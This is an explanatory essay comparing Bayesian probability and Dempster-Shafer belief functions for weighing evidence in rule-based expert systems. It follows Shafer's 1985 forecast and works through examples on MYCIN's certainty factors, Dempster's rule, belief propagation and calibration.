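# When Bayesian Methods and When Belief Functions Suit an Expert System

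## What was claimed, and about what kind of system?

An expert system is a computer program that stores the knowledge of specialists in a narrow field and uses it to diagnose, classify or advise. Researchers built the earliest ones in the 1960s and 1970s for tasks such as working out the structure of a chemical compound, choosing a drug for an infection or deciding whether to drill at a site. Specialists in medicine and geology are seldom certain of their conclusions, so a program that gives similar advice needs a way to weigh evidence that supports a conclusion without proving it.

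Builders of expert systems could weigh evidence using either of two mathematical theories. Bayesian methods, which go back to Thomas Bayes in the eighteenth century, assign probabilities to the possible answers and revise them as evidence comes in. Belief functions, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s, measure how far the evidence supports each answer or group of answers, and can leave part of the belief uncommitted. Shafer (1985), in *Probability Judgment in Artificial Intelligence*, forecast that the two theories would settle into different kinds of expert system. He had in mind programs from a particular period, and named MYCIN and PROSPECTOR as two of them.

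### Two programs made of rules

MYCIN, developed at Stanford University in the early 1970s, advised physicians on which drugs to give patients with bacterial infections. According to *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* (Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1984), its developers first wanted a program that would monitor prescriptions and warn of bad ones. They soon realized that such a program would need an expert's knowledge of antibiotics anyway, so they modelled MYCIN on a hospital's infectious-disease consultant instead.

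The program's two main parts were a knowledge base and an inference engine. The knowledge base held what the specialists had told the programmers, mostly as production rules of the form "if A and B, then C". The inference engine determined which rules to use and when. It usually worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying the infecting organism. It found the rules that could settle the matter, then looked for the evidence those rules required. If that evidence was itself the conclusion of another rule, the engine repeated the process until it reached a question the physician could answer at the terminal in a word or two.

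Before turning to rules, the group tried to draw medical knowledge as a network of linked concepts, but found infectious disease too untidy for it. Getting the knowledge out of the specialists was a larger problem. In *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form*, a chapter of the same 1984 book, the builders recall that it was useless to ask the physicians for everything they knew. They got further by discussing one difficult patient at a time and pressing the physicians to justify each decision. This produced small pieces of knowledge, each of which became a rule that a physician could read and criticise without knowing any programming. Shortliffe could quickly turn the rules from a meeting into a working prototype, and the physicians could see what their own statements led to.

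All of this depended on modularity, the freedom to add or remove one rule without revising the rest. The physicians also did not have to worry about the order of the rules. MYCIN had about 200 rules in 1975 and about 500 by the time of the 1984 book, and it probably could not have grown that way if every new rule had required revising the old ones.

PROSPECTOR, a consultation program developed at the research institute SRI, did a similar job for geologists. It represented types of ore deposit as networks of inference rules (Hart, Duda and Einaudi, *PROSPECTOR*, 1978). It mainly served exploration geologists in the early stages of investigating a possible drilling site, and it predicted a previously unknown molybdenum deposit in Washington State.

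### Why the rules needed numbers

DENDRAL, the Stanford chemistry program from which MYCIN descended, got by with rules that either held or did not. MYCIN's medical rules could not be so definite. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, another chapter of the MYCIN builders' book, reports that their physicians said a set of findings "suggests" a conclusion or "lends credence to" it. Several such rules might bear on the same organism in the same patient, so the program needed a way to combine their weight.

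The builders' answer was the certainty factor, a number between −1 and 1 attached to a rule. A factor of 1 means that the evidence proves the conclusion, −1 that it disproves it, and 0 that it makes no difference. A rule then looks like this (the factor is for illustration):

*If the organism is gram-positive and grows in clumps, then it is Staphylococcus (0.7).*

Gram-positive bacteria are those that hold a standard laboratory stain. Suppose another rule, about the site of the infection, also supports Staphylococcus, with a factor of 0.4. MYCIN combined two supporting factors x and y as x + y − xy, which here gives 0.7 + 0.4 − 0.28 = 0.82. The factor of 0.7 leaves a gap of 0.3 between the support and certainty, and the new rule closes 40% of that gap. A third rule with a factor of 0.3 would close 30% of what remained and bring the total to 0.874. The order of the rules does not affect the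 result, as modularity requires.

In MYCIN's formula, support builds up quickly: ten rules with a modest 0.3 each yield 0.97. Opposing evidence caused a worse problem. MYCIN at first kept separate running totals for and against a hypothesis, and subtracted the second from the first. Eight or nine favourable rules might bring the support to 0.999, and then a single unfavourable rule of 0.8 would reduce the result to 0.199, just under the threshold of 0.2 below which the program ignored a conclusion. The builders changed the formula for opposing evidence, so that the same case came out above 0.99. Despite this very large difference, they judged MYCIN's decisions excellent both before and after the change.

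It was also unclear what certainty factors measured. A few came from published studies of how often a disease occurs, but most combined how likely a conclusion was with how serious a mistake would be. One rule pointed to the bacterium Pseudomonas in burned patients and left out other organisms that also infect burns, because Pseudomonas is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics. A low factor could mean either that the evidence raised the probability by a small and fairly definite amount or that the physician doubted the rule itself. Still, Schocken, in *The Rational and Computational Scope of Probabilistic Rule-Based Expert Systems*, judged certainty factors in the mid-1980s to be the most widely used method in applied expert systems, largely because popular software kits for building such systems included them.

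### The trouble with a full Bayesian analysis

Probability theory was the obvious alternative, and the MYCIN group tried it before giving it up. Explaining why requires a few definitions. A probability is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how likely something is. It can describe a long-run frequency, such as a coin landing heads about half the time, or a person's degree of belief about a one-time event. A conditional probability is the probability of one thing assuming another is true, such as the probability of rain given dark clouds.

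In a simplified example that leaves out other causes, a patient's jaundice must come from hepatitis, cirrhosis, a gallstone or pancreatic cancer. This list of possible answers, exactly one of which is assumed to be true, is called a frame of discernment, or frame. The prior of gallstones is their probability before the physician takes account of new evidence, such as a blood test result. The likelihood is the probability of that result if gallstones are the cause. It runs from the disease to the finding, while a MYCIN rule runs from the finding to the disease, which is the direction in which a physician gives advice.

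Two things are independent if learning about one doesn't help you predict the other. Fever and cough are not independent, since influenza causes both. But they may be roughly independent among people who have influenza, where knowing that someone has a cough doesn't help much in predicting whether they have a fever. Statisticians call this conditional independence, and the dispute over Bayesian expert systems centered on it.

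Suppose that ten yes-or-no findings bear on the jaundice patient. They can occur in 1,024 combinations, and a complete analysis needs the probability of each combination under each of the four diseases, or more than 4,000 numbers. An eleventh finding doubles the total. If the findings are conditionally independent given each disease, 40 numbers are enough. Schocken reports that many builders concluded that Bayesian updating was feasible only under an independence assumption that real problems rarely satisfy.

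Shafer described the difficulty as a clash with modularity. A Bayesian design specifies exactly which probability judgments it requires, so a developer can't add or remove one as if it were a production rule. Duda, Hart and Nilsson (1976), in *Subjective Bayesian Methods For Rule-Based Inference Systems*, also observed that the fields where people wanted such programs lacked adequate statistical samples, which left the judgment of human experts. They still kept to Bayesian ideas and asked the experts for the probabilities, and their method went into PROSPECTOR. In Shafer's account, PROSPECTOR had "quasi-Bayesian" rules of combination and some improvised limits on modularity, while the MYCIN group kept modularity and improvised the arithmetic.

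Another complaint was that a probability of 0.7 for a hypothesis forces a probability of 0.3 for its negation, whereas the physicians did not want a finding that partly supports Staphylococcus to count partly against it. Part of this complaint confuses the level of a probability with a change in it. Evidence that raises the probability of a hypothesis from 0.1 to 0.3 only supports the hypothesis, even though its negation still has a probability of 0.7. Heckerman (1985), in *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, stressed that a certainty factor is a change in belief, not a level of belief, and that people had often confused the two.

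Heckerman also showed that certainty factors did not avoid the independence problem. Shortliffe and Buchanan had defined them from probabilities. A factor of 0.7 closes 70% of the distance from the present probability to 1, and a factor of −0.5 removes half of the present probability. If the probability starts at 0.4, applying the two in that order takes it to 0.82 and then 0.41, while the opposite order takes it to 0.2 and then 0.76. The formula for combining factors gives the same result in any order, so the definition contradicted it. Heckerman found other probabilistic readings that do agree with the requirements behind the formula, but they hold only if the pieces of evidence for a hypothesis are conditionally independent, both when it is true and when it is false. The builders had assumed this without stating it, since a rule can stand alone only if its strength does not depend on which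 other rules have already applied. Schocken reached a similar result with a different argument. He guessed that the programs worked as well as they did because experienced builders broke a problem into finer intermediate steps until independence roughly held.

This seems right, and it removes much of the case for certainty factors as a way to avoid Bayesian methods. But it does not supply the missing probabilities, and their absence was a reason to consider belief functions.

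### How belief functions reached artificial intelligence

Shafer published the theory as a book, *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence*, in 1976, and for five years hardly anyone took it up. Shafer (2016), in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40*, recalls that this changed abruptly in August 1981, when three groups of Californian researchers at an international conference on artificial intelligence in Vancouver presented papers recommending the book for reasoning under uncertainty. Jeff Barnett of the aerospace firm Northrop coined the name "Dempster-Shafer theory". Tom Garvey's group at SRI called it evidential reasoning. Leonard Friedman of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory suggested using the theory in systems such as MYCIN and PROSPECTOR.

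All the groups behind the three conference papers had heard of the book from John Lowrance, a doctoral student who toured the Californian laboratories with a job talk in 1980, so the papers were not independent discoveries. Lowrance got his copy from Nils Nilsson, who got it from Richard Duda. Nilsson and Duda were two of the three men behind PROSPECTOR's Bayesian method.

Gordon and Shortliffe (1984), of the MYCIN group, were also drawn to the theory. In *The Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence*, they focused on how it handles evidence that narrows the set of hypotheses without singling one out. A laboratory smear may show that an organism is gram-negative, which supports a whole group of bacteria but doesn't indicate which one is responsible. A belief function can assign support to the group without dividing it among the members. They also noted that Dempster's rule, the theory's method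 of combining evidence, reduces to MYCIN's own formula, x + y − xy, when two pieces of evidence support exactly the same hypothesis. They had worked out a proposal for using the theory but had not implemented it in MYCIN or tested it.

Shafer thought belief functions appealed to builders of expert systems largely because they are modular. Dempster's rule lets builders add or remove any item of evidence if it is independent of the others. He called this a difference of degree, because someone still has to judge whether the items are independent and construct a more complicated argument if they are not.

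### The forecast

Shafer wrote his paper for a 1985 workshop on uncertainty in artificial intelligence in Los Angeles. In the second-to-last paragraph, he expected both Bayesian and belief-function designs to find their niches "in the next few years". He thought Bayesian designs would predominate in systems that people use repeatedly, under conditions so constant that the answers can be pictured as "determined at random with known chances". Belief-function designs would be more successful in systems where each use is a "relatively unusual conjunction of different small worlds of experience". He expected systems of either kind to fit only certain narrow problems and to "fall far short of the flexibility of human probability judgment".

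A small world of experience is a limited body of experience that supports a judgment of its own. In the paper's running example, an acquaintance called Fred, who is sometimes careless with the truth, says the streets are slippery, while a thermometer that has been reliable for years suggests they are not. You can judge how far to trust Fred from long acquaintance and how far to trust the thermometer from its record, but nobody has kept statistics on mornings when the two disagree.

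Shafer offered no data for any of this. He introduced the forecast with "I believe" and cited no trial of the two methods on the same task and no count of the systems in use. He argued that a probability judgment is convincing only to the extent that experience supports each number in it, and that a Bayesian argument usually needs more numbers. He was also a founder of the theory of belief functions, but he wrote that his examples were meant to show that belief functions are sometimes the more convincing choice, "not that this is always or even usually the case".

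"Predominate" means to be in wider use, but "more successful" could mean either wider use or better answers, and a count of working systems would not test the second meaning. The two niches also leave out some systems, such as a program that runs every day while conditions change. MYCIN is hard to place. As a consultation program it was meant for repeated use, which sounds Bayesian, but its builders had noticed that physicians were most likely to want advice on unusual cases, and most of its numbers came from judgment rather than recorded frequencies. Shafer did not assign MYCIN or PROSPECTOR to either niche.

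Shafer had low expectations for both kinds of system because he disagreed with the people who had taken up production rules. They thought loose, modular rules had something like the flexibility of human thought. Shafer held that people are flexible because they can design a probability argument as well as carry it out. Designing one means deciding which questions to ask, which evidence to treat separately and how to put the judgments together. He called developing that capacity the deepest challenge for probability in artificial intelligence. In MYCIN and PROSPECTOR, the programmers and their specialists had done the designing before anyone used the system.

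## How does each method turn evidence into a degree of belief?

A Bayesian argument uses probabilities for the possible answers and for the evidence under each answer, while a belief-function argument uses only probabilities about the evidence itself, such as how often a witness tells the truth. Shafer explained the difference through games of chance, which both theories use as a standard of comparison.

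### Games of chance as a measuring scale

Shafer developed this idea with the psychologist Amos Tversky. Their paper *Weighing Evidence* (1983) describes a probability judgment as a thought experiment that is only as good as the questions in it. Suppose you want to estimate how many eggs the United States produces each day. You could guess the number of chickens and how many eggs each one lays, or the number of people, how many eggs each one eats, and an allowance for waste and exports. Most people know more about how many eggs a person eats than how many a chicken lays, so the second thought experiment is better designed.

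A probability judgment needs a scale as well as good questions. Games of chance provide one because nearly everyone agrees on their probabilities. If someone draws a ball without looking from an urn of 70 red balls and 30 white ones, 0.7 is a sensible degree of belief that it is red. Giving a geologist's hypothesis a probability of 0.7 then means that the evidence supports it about as strongly as knowing the urn's contents supports the belief that the ball is red. In his 2016 recollections, Shafer traced this comparison to the French mathematicians Joseph Bertrand and Émile Borel. He called the standard cases canonical examples and the approach constructive probability, because a person constructs the number by making the comparison.

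In the standard example for Bayesian methods, the answer is decided by chance, and we know the chances. When we apply these methods to a patient's disease, we judge that our evidence is as strong as it would be if the disease had been chosen at random with known chances, whether or not it really was.

In the standard example for belief functions, chance determines what a message means. Shafer and Tversky imagine a machine with a known chance *s* of being in a mode where it broadcasts only truths. Otherwise, it is in a mode where nobody can predict what it will do. If it announces that a bridge has collapsed, there is a chance *s* that the message means that the bridge has collapsed and a chance 1 − *s* that it means nothing. These chances describe the machine's mode, and the example doesn't specify how often bridges collapse. George Hooper, an English bishop, reasoned about witnesses in much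 the same way in 1699.

For evidence more complicated than a yes-or-no report from a doubtful source, Shafer and Tversky imagine a sender who picks a code at random from a list and sends a message in it. The receiver knows the list and the chance of each code, but not which code the sender used. He decodes the message with each code in turn and gets a different meaning each time. The chance of each code becomes the weight of the meaning it gives.

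Many Bayesians reject the idea that there is a choice of standard examples. Bruno de Finetti argued that degrees of belief must obey the rules of probability, because otherwise they expose a person to a certain loss. Suppose I will buy or sell, at a price I name, a ticket that pays one dollar if it rains tomorrow, and another that pays one dollar if it doesn't. If I name 60 cents for each, someone can sell me both for $1.20, and I will collect only one dollar whether or not it rains. In 1986, the statistician John Pratt told Shafer that looking for other kinds of rationality was "a waste of time". In *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions*, Shafer (1992) asked why anyone should have to name a single price for both buying and selling, or bet at all against people who may know more.

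De Finetti's argument constrains people who already have such prices, but it doesn't help them find the prices, which was the difficulty for the builders of MYCIN and PROSPECTOR. Shafer and Tversky add that gamblers usually bet on a team because they think it will win, and do not work out what they think from their bets.

### Bayes's theorem

Bayes's theorem gives the probability of an answer H after someone has learned evidence E:

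P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / [the sum of P(Hᵢ) × P(E | Hᵢ) over every possible answer Hᵢ]

Here P(H) is the prior, P(E | H) is the likelihood, and P(H | E) is the posterior. Bayes' rule multiplies each answer's prior by its likelihood, then divides each product by their total so that the posteriors add up to 1.

With made-up numbers, the jaundice patient's priors are 0.4 for hepatitis, 0.2 for cirrhosis, 0.3 for gallstones and 0.1 for pancreatic cancer. A test comes back positive, which happens in 10% of patients with hepatitis or cirrhosis, 60% of those with gallstones and 30% of those with pancreatic cancer. Multiplying each prior by the matching percentage gives 0.04, 0.02, 0.18 and 0.03, which add up to 0.27. The probability of gallstones therefore rises from 0.3 to 0.18/0.27, or about 0.67.

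Bayes's theorem does not determine which facts should count as the evidence E and which should go into the prior. Shafer wrote that this is usually the most important choice in a Bayesian analysis. Shafer and Tversky describe a spectator at a swimming race who wants the probability that the leader will hold on. She knows the swimmer well, so she judges directly how likely he is to keep up his pace, slow down or collapse, and how likely he is to win in each case. She uses everything she knows to make each judgment and never applies the theorem. They call this a total-evidence design. In a conditioning design, she would set a prior as if she did not know some fact, such as his time for the first 1,000 yards, and then use the theorem to update on that fact.

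Conditioning therefore gives the judge more to assess. If the swimmer's fast start is her best evidence and she saves it for the likelihoods, she needs other evidence to support the prior. She also needs to know how often he would start this fast if he were going to lose. Shafer objects to making all evidence pass through the theorem because people use up their best evidence and then have more questions to answer than before.

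### Mass, belief and plausibility

*Uncertainty Analysis using Belief Functions* (Denœux, 2021) introduces belief functions with a murder case. The three suspects, Peter, John and Mary, make up the frame. A short-sighted witness saw the murderer but could tell only that it was a man. The witness is also drunk 20% of the time, and his report then provides no information.

With a chance of 0.8, then, the evidence means "Peter or John", and with a chance of 0.2 it means "any of the three". These two numbers are the masses. In symbols, a mass function *m* assigns a number from 0 to 1 to each set of answers, so that the numbers add up to 1 and the empty set gets 0:

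m({Peter, John}) = 0.8 and m({Peter, John, Mary}) = 0.2

The mass 0.8 stays on the pair. The witness gave no reason to divide it between the two men, equally or otherwise.

The belief in a set A, written Bel(A), is the total mass on subsets of A, so it measures how far the evidence implies A. The plausibility, Pl(A), is the total mass on sets that overlap A, so it measures how far the evidence leaves A possible.

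Bel(A) = the sum of m(B) over every set B contained in A

Pl(A) = 1 − Bel(not A) = the sum of m(B) over every set B that shares an answer with A

For Peter alone, the belief is 0 and the plausibility is 1, since no evidence points to him in particular or counts against him. For Mary, the belief is 0 and the plausibility is 0.2. The belief that the murderer is a man is 0.8, but the belief that it is a woman is 0, because the remaining 0.2 is not committed to either sex.

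A person with no evidence puts a mass of 1 on the whole frame, so every single answer has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1. A Bayesian expressing ignorance about the jaundice patient might give each of the four causes a probability of 0.25, but Denœux points out that such numbers depend on how finely someone has divided the list. If a physician splits pancreatic cancer into two types, the probability of gallstones falls from 0.25 to 0.2 although nobody has learned anything. A Bayesian can answer that a sensible prior comes from medical records rather than from counting entries in a list, which is a good answer where there are records.

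### Dempster's rule

Now the police find a blond hair at the scene. John and Mary are blond, but Peter is not. The hair matters only if someone cleaned the room before the crime, and there is a 60% chance of that. So we assign a mass of 0.6 to {John, Mary} and 0.4 to the whole frame.

Dempster's rule combines the two items by pairing every possible meaning of one with every possible meaning of the other. If the witness's sobriety has nothing to do with the cleaning, their chances multiply:

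- Sober witness, clean room: 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and the murderer is John.
- Sober witness, uncleaned room: 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, and it is Peter or John.
- Drunk witness, clean room: 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, and it is John or Mary.
- Drunk witness, uncleaned room: 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, and it could be anyone.

Neither item of evidence pointed to John alone, but combining them gives him a belief of 0.48 and a plausibility of 1. Peter's plausibility falls to 0.40, and Mary's stays at 0.20.

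In this case every pair of meanings was consistent. Often some are not. If Mary were the only blond suspect, a sober witness and a clean room would contradict each other, because the murderer can't be both a man and Mary. The combination with a chance of 0.48 could not have happened, so Dempster's rule discards it and divides what remains by 1 − 0.48 to bring the total back to 1. The discarded share is the conflict, written κ. The general rule, for any non-empty set A, is

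m(A) = [the sum of m₁(B) × m₂(C) over every B and C whose common part is exactly A] / (1 − κ)

where κ is the sum of m₁(B) × m₂(C) over every B and C that have nothing in common. The order in which the evidence arrives makes no difference to the result.

Bayesian conditioning is a special case of this rule. If all the mass lies on single answers, belief and plausibility are equal and are ordinary probabilities. Paul Black's *Is Shafer General Bayes?* (1987) gives an example in which A, B and C have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. New evidence puts a mass of 1 on {A, B}. Dempster's rule removes C and rescales A and B to 2/3 and 1/3, as conditioning would. Belief functions are the more general theory in this technical sense. Shafer thought the more useful contrast was that a belief-function argument has a probability model for the evidence, while a Bayesian argument has one for the answer.

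### What Fred's word is worth

Shafer's example of Fred lets us compare the two methods on the same facts. Fred is truthful 80% of the time and carelessly says whatever comes into his head the other 20%. He now says the streets are slippery.

If Fred is being truthful, the streets are slippery, but if he is being careless, they may or may not be. So 0.8 of the mass, the probability that he is truthful, goes to "yes", and the other 0.2 goes to the whole frame, {yes, no}. This gives Bel(yes) = 0.8 and Bel(no) = 0, because a careless statement, unlike a lie, is no evidence that the streets are safe.

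A Bayesian argument needs two more numbers. One is *p*, the prior probability that the streets are slippery, judged without Fred's remark. The other is *q*, the chance that a careless remark of Fred's happens to be true. Fred could have come to say "slippery" in three ways:

- The streets are slippery and he is being truthful: 0.8*p*.
- The streets are slippery, and he is careless but right by luck: 0.2*pq*.
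- The streets are not slippery, and he is careless and wrong: 0.2(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

The posterior probability is the share of the total in which the streets are slippery:

P(slippery | Fred's remark) = (0.8p + 0.2pq) / (0.8p + 0.2pq + 0.2(1 − p)(1 − q))

Shafer didn't put numbers into this formula. The table shows the results for three pairs of values, along with the probability that Fred was being truthful, which is 0.8*p* divided by the same total.

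| Prior *p* | Careless remark true, *q* | Streets are slippery | Fred was truthful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

The table shows that the Bayesian probability can be below 0.8 even when Bel(yes) = 0.8. With a prior of 0.1, it can be less than 0.4. With an even prior, the formula reduces to 0.8 + 0.2*q*, which is never below 0.8, so the mistake of reading Bel(yes) as a minimum probability is easy to miss.

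The last column explains the gap. When slippery streets are unlikely to begin with, Fred's report of them makes it more likely that he is being careless, so a Bayesian gives him less than an 80% chance of being reliable this time. The belief-function argument keeps that chance at 80%. Kathryn Laskey (1989), in *Belief in Belief Functions*, argues that the methods differ because a belief function does not condition on parts of the evidence for which nobody has specified probabilities. In this example, nobody has specified probabilities for what Fred said.

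Shafer called it "fundamentally misguided" to argue that the Bayesian formula gives the right answer, even if we don't know what it is, and that 0.8 is simply a mistake. The formula gives the correct probability only if the situation resembles a game of chance, and he doubted that anyone could fit Fred's careless moods into such a picture. He thought *q* might well be a weaker point than *p*, since most people have some idea of the weather but nobody keeps track of how often Fred is right by accident.

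Whether a degree of belief can be read as a lower bound on a probability has been harder to settle. The mathematics allows this reading, because for any belief function there is a set of probability distributions that never fall below it. Enrique Ruspini, John Lowrance and Thomas Strat still defended it in the early 1990s. In his 1992 response, Shafer gives the example of a woman called Betty who tells him that a tree has fallen on his car. Witnesses like her have been reliable 90% of the time, which gives him a degree of belief of 0.9, but none of the earlier witnesses mentioned a tree. The 90% is a frequency among reports on all sorts of subjects, so it does not bound the frequency of anything to do with trees and cars. As recently as 2022, the philosopher Nicholas Smith argued in *Respecting evidence* that belief functions are a separate model from sets of probabilities.

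The two readings lead to different results. Someone who reasons with a set of probabilities and has no idea what *p* is must allow every value from 0 to 1. The formula then also gives every value from 0 to 1, so this person learns nothing from Fred's remark, whereas Shafer's method gives 0.8.

This is an advantage only when there is no good evidence about *p*. If Fred says the streets are icy in July, a degree of belief of 0.8 is absurd. Shafer accepted that where experience supports *p* and *q*, the Bayesian argument is more convincing because it takes more evidence into account. A user of belief functions can also enter the weather as a separate item of evidence. Putting masses of 0.1 on "yes" and 0.9 on "no" and combining them with Fred's remark by Dempster's rule gives 0.1/(0.1 + 0.18), or about 0.36. Whatever the prior, this method gives the same result as a Bayesian argument with *q*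 equal to 1/6, although nobody judged *q* to have that value.

### Fred against the thermometer

Shafer then adds the thermometer, which reads 31 degrees Fahrenheit, just below freezing. He knows that traffic keeps ice from forming on the streets at that temperature. He gives the thermometer a 99% chance of working. Fred hasn't been near it that morning, so Shafer treats Fred's truthfulness and the thermometer's condition as independent and multiplies their probabilities.

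| Fred | Thermometer | Initial chance | Chance after rescaling | Are the streets slippery? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| truthful | working | 0.792 | 0 | contradiction |
| truthful | not working | 0.008 | 0.04 | yes |
| careless | working | 0.198 | 0.95 | no |
| careless | not working | 0.002 | 0.01 | yes or no |

The first row is by far the most likely before anyone looks at the messages. But it can't be true, because a truthful Fred and a working thermometer would not contradict each other. Dempster's rule removes that row's 0.792 and divides the other rows by the remaining 0.208, which gives Bel(yes) = 0.04 and Bel(no) = 0.95, with 0.01 uncommitted. Belief in yes falls from 0.8 on Fred's word alone to 0.04 because the thermometer is 20 times less likely to fail than Fred is to be careless.

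If the thermometer had agreed with Fred, the formula MYCIN used for two supporting rules would have given a combined belief of 0.8 + 0.99 − 0.792 = 0.998.

The Bayesian argument needs a third extra number, the chance that a broken thermometer gives the right answer by luck. If *p*, *q* and this number are all 0.5, the probability of slippery streets is 0.043. The belief-function argument gives a belief of 0.038 and a plausibility of 0.048, so here the choice of method hardly matters. With *p* at 0.1, the Bayesian answer drops to about 0.005. The Bayesian argument used five numbers, three of them guesses, while the belief-function argument used two.

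When the sources disagree strongly, rescaling makes the result sensitive to small changes in how much each source is trusted. If Shafer had trusted the thermometer 90% instead of 99%, Bel(yes) would have been 0.29 instead of 0.04. *Neural Networks with Differentiable Belief-Function Layers* (2026) shows that this sensitivity grows without limit as the conflict κ approaches 1, because the rule divides by 1 − κ. Zadeh and others found cases of extreme conflict in which the rule gives strange answers. The multiplication also fails if the sources are dependent, for example if Fred tends to be careless just when the thermometer is broken.

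### The cost of computing with sets

The frame for the slippery streets has two answers and three non-empty subsets. Each additional answer doubles the number of subsets, so a frame with ten answers has 1,023 non-empty ones. A belief function may put mass on any of them, while a Bayesian needs only ten probabilities. Combining two such belief functions directly could mean checking more than a million pairs of sets. Black concluded that belief functions were at an exponential disadvantage to ordinary probability.

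Denœux thinks this is rarely an obstacle in practice. Most single items of evidence are simple. Fred's remark and the blond hair, for example, each put mass on only two sets. Many users want only the most plausible single answer, and they can find it by multiplying the plausibilities from each item of evidence, without working out the combined masses. In the murder case the products are 1 × 0.4 for Peter, 1 × 1 for John and 0.2 × 1 for Mary. If there are still too many sets, a program can merge those with the smallest masses into one larger set, at some loss of precision. However, *A New Method for Multinomial Inference using Dempster-Shafer Theory* (2024) reports that Dempster's own method needs a lot of computation to estimate the proportions of many categories from a sample.

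Both methods faced a larger difficulty. An expert system usually deals with many questions at once, and the combinations of answers multiply as the jaundice patient's findings did. Twenty yes-or-no questions have 1,048,576 possible combinations. Belief functions work with sets of these combinations, and the number of such sets has more than 300,000 digits.

The solution came from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who in the early 1980s was looking for ways to update probabilities in a network of causes and effects. Pearl found that if the network is a tree, meaning that its links never form a loop, a program can do the updating in small steps between neighbouring questions. Shafer came to the same kind of structure through belief functions. In 1984 Gordon and Shortliffe sent him a paper with an approximate version of Dempster's rule for diseases arranged in a hierarchy. He saw that they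 didn't need the approximation, and with his colleagues at the University of Kansas he worked out an exact method for more general trees. *Propagation of Belief Functions*, by Shenoy, Shafer and Mellouli (1986), showed that Pearl's scheme and the one for disease hierarchies were special cases of a single procedure. The paper credited the basic idea to Pearl.

The saving comes from the same trick as taking out a common factor in school algebra. Suppose one body of evidence G connects freezing weather with slippery streets, and another, H, connects slippery streets with late buses. To learn about the weather and the streets, a program could work out all eight combinations of the three answers and then add up over the buses. But G doesn't involve the buses, so the program can first reduce H to what it implies about the streets, and only then combine it with G:

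the sum over *z* of G(x, y) × H(y, z) = G(x, y) × the sum over *z* of H(y, z)

Here *x*, *y* and *z* stand for the weather, the streets and the buses.

In a larger tree, each node stands for a small group of questions and holds the evidence about them. The program starts at the tips, where it reduces the evidence to the questions that each tip shares with its neighbour and passes the result along as a message. At an inner node, it waits for messages from every neighbour but one, combines them with the evidence already there, reduces the result in the same way, and sends it to the remaining neighbour. Once messages have gone both ways along every link, the program combines everything at each node to get the answer for that group of questions in light of all the evidence. A tree with *n* nodes takes 3*n* − 2 of these steps. If the 20 yes-or-no questions form a chain, the nodes are the 19 neighbouring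 pairs, and the program takes 55 small steps.

In *An Axiomatic Framework for Bayesian and Belief-function Propagation*, Shenoy and Shafer (1988) stated the conditions a method must meet for this to work. The main ones are that the order of combining evidence must not matter, that a program may drop questions in stages, and that it may take out factors as in the equation above. Probabilities meet these conditions if the program combines evidence by multiplying and drops a question by adding up the probabilities over its answers. Belief functions meet them if the program combines evidence by Dempster's rule and drops a question by deleting it from every set that has mass. The same program structure can therefore serve both methods.

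With either method, someone has to build the tree by breaking the problem into pieces that each involve only a few questions. Shenoy and Shafer note that Bayesians often get these pieces from a causal model, while users of belief functions generally get them by sorting the evidence into independent items. If the pieces form loops, the program has to merge questions into larger groups until the loops are gone. The best way to merge them can be very hard to find, and the amount of computation depends mainly on the size of the largest group. A group of four yes-or-no questions has 16 combinations of answers but 65,535 non-empty sets of those combinations, so belief functions still take more computation when the evidence assigns mass to many of those sets.

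## Why should stable, repeated use favour Bayesian methods?

The Bayesian argument about Fred needed two numbers, *p* and *q*, that were hard to get. But suppose a road department had heard from Fred every winter morning for years and recorded the state of the streets each time. It could count how often the streets were slippery on the mornings when he said so, without needing a theory of his carelessness. The case for Bayesian methods in systems that are used repeatedly starts from such records.

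### What repetition supplies

The standard error is the typical size of the error in a rate estimated from a sample. For a true rate *p* and *n* independent cases, it is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. If the true rate is 80%, the standard error is 8 percentage points after 25 cases and 0.8 after 2,500. So 25 cases usually give an estimate between 64% and 96%, while 2,500 usually give one between 78% and 82%.

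Likelihoods take longer to learn than priors because the rate of positive tests in a disease can be estimated only from patients who have it. If a tenth of the 2,500 patients have pancreatic cancer and 30% of those with the cancer test positive on a blood test, the standard error of that 30% is about 0.03.

Records make the belief-function argument's estimate of Fred's truthfulness more precise, but they help the Bayesian argument more because they supply the numbers it lacked.

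Repeated use also produces outcomes against which a system's probabilities can be checked. Shafer and Tversky observed that a surveyor can compare two methods by trying them where the true measurements are known, but that probability judgments can't always be tested this way. They can be when a system has handled thousands of similar cases. The simplest check is calibration. Of the patients to whom a program gives an 80% chance of appendicitis, about 80% should turn out to have it. If only 70% do, the program can report 70% for such patients in future, which is called recalibration.

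Calibration alone is a weak test. A program that gives every patient the hospital's average rate is perfectly calibrated but gives doctors no information about any one patient. Scoring rules penalise both poor calibration and uninformative forecasts. The best known is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose 80% of a group of patients have appendicitis. A forecast of 0.8 for each of them scores 0.16 on average, while 0.6 scores 0.20 and 0.99 scores 0.196, so forecasts that are too cautious or too confident both score worse. Someone who can tell that three-quarters of the group have a 95% chance and the rest a 35% chance scores 0.09.

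A belief function needs an extra step before anyone can score it, because a belief of 0.8 with a plausibility of 1, for example, does not predict a particular frequency.

Lindley (1987), in *The Probability Approach to the Treatment of Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence*, used scoring rules to help argue more broadly that probability is the only satisfactory description of uncertainty. He challenged supporters of other methods to name anything that probability could not do better, and he did not restrict his claim to repeated events. However, the score for a single forecast means little. If someone forecasts 0.8 and the event does not happen, the forecaster may have been wrong or merely unlucky.

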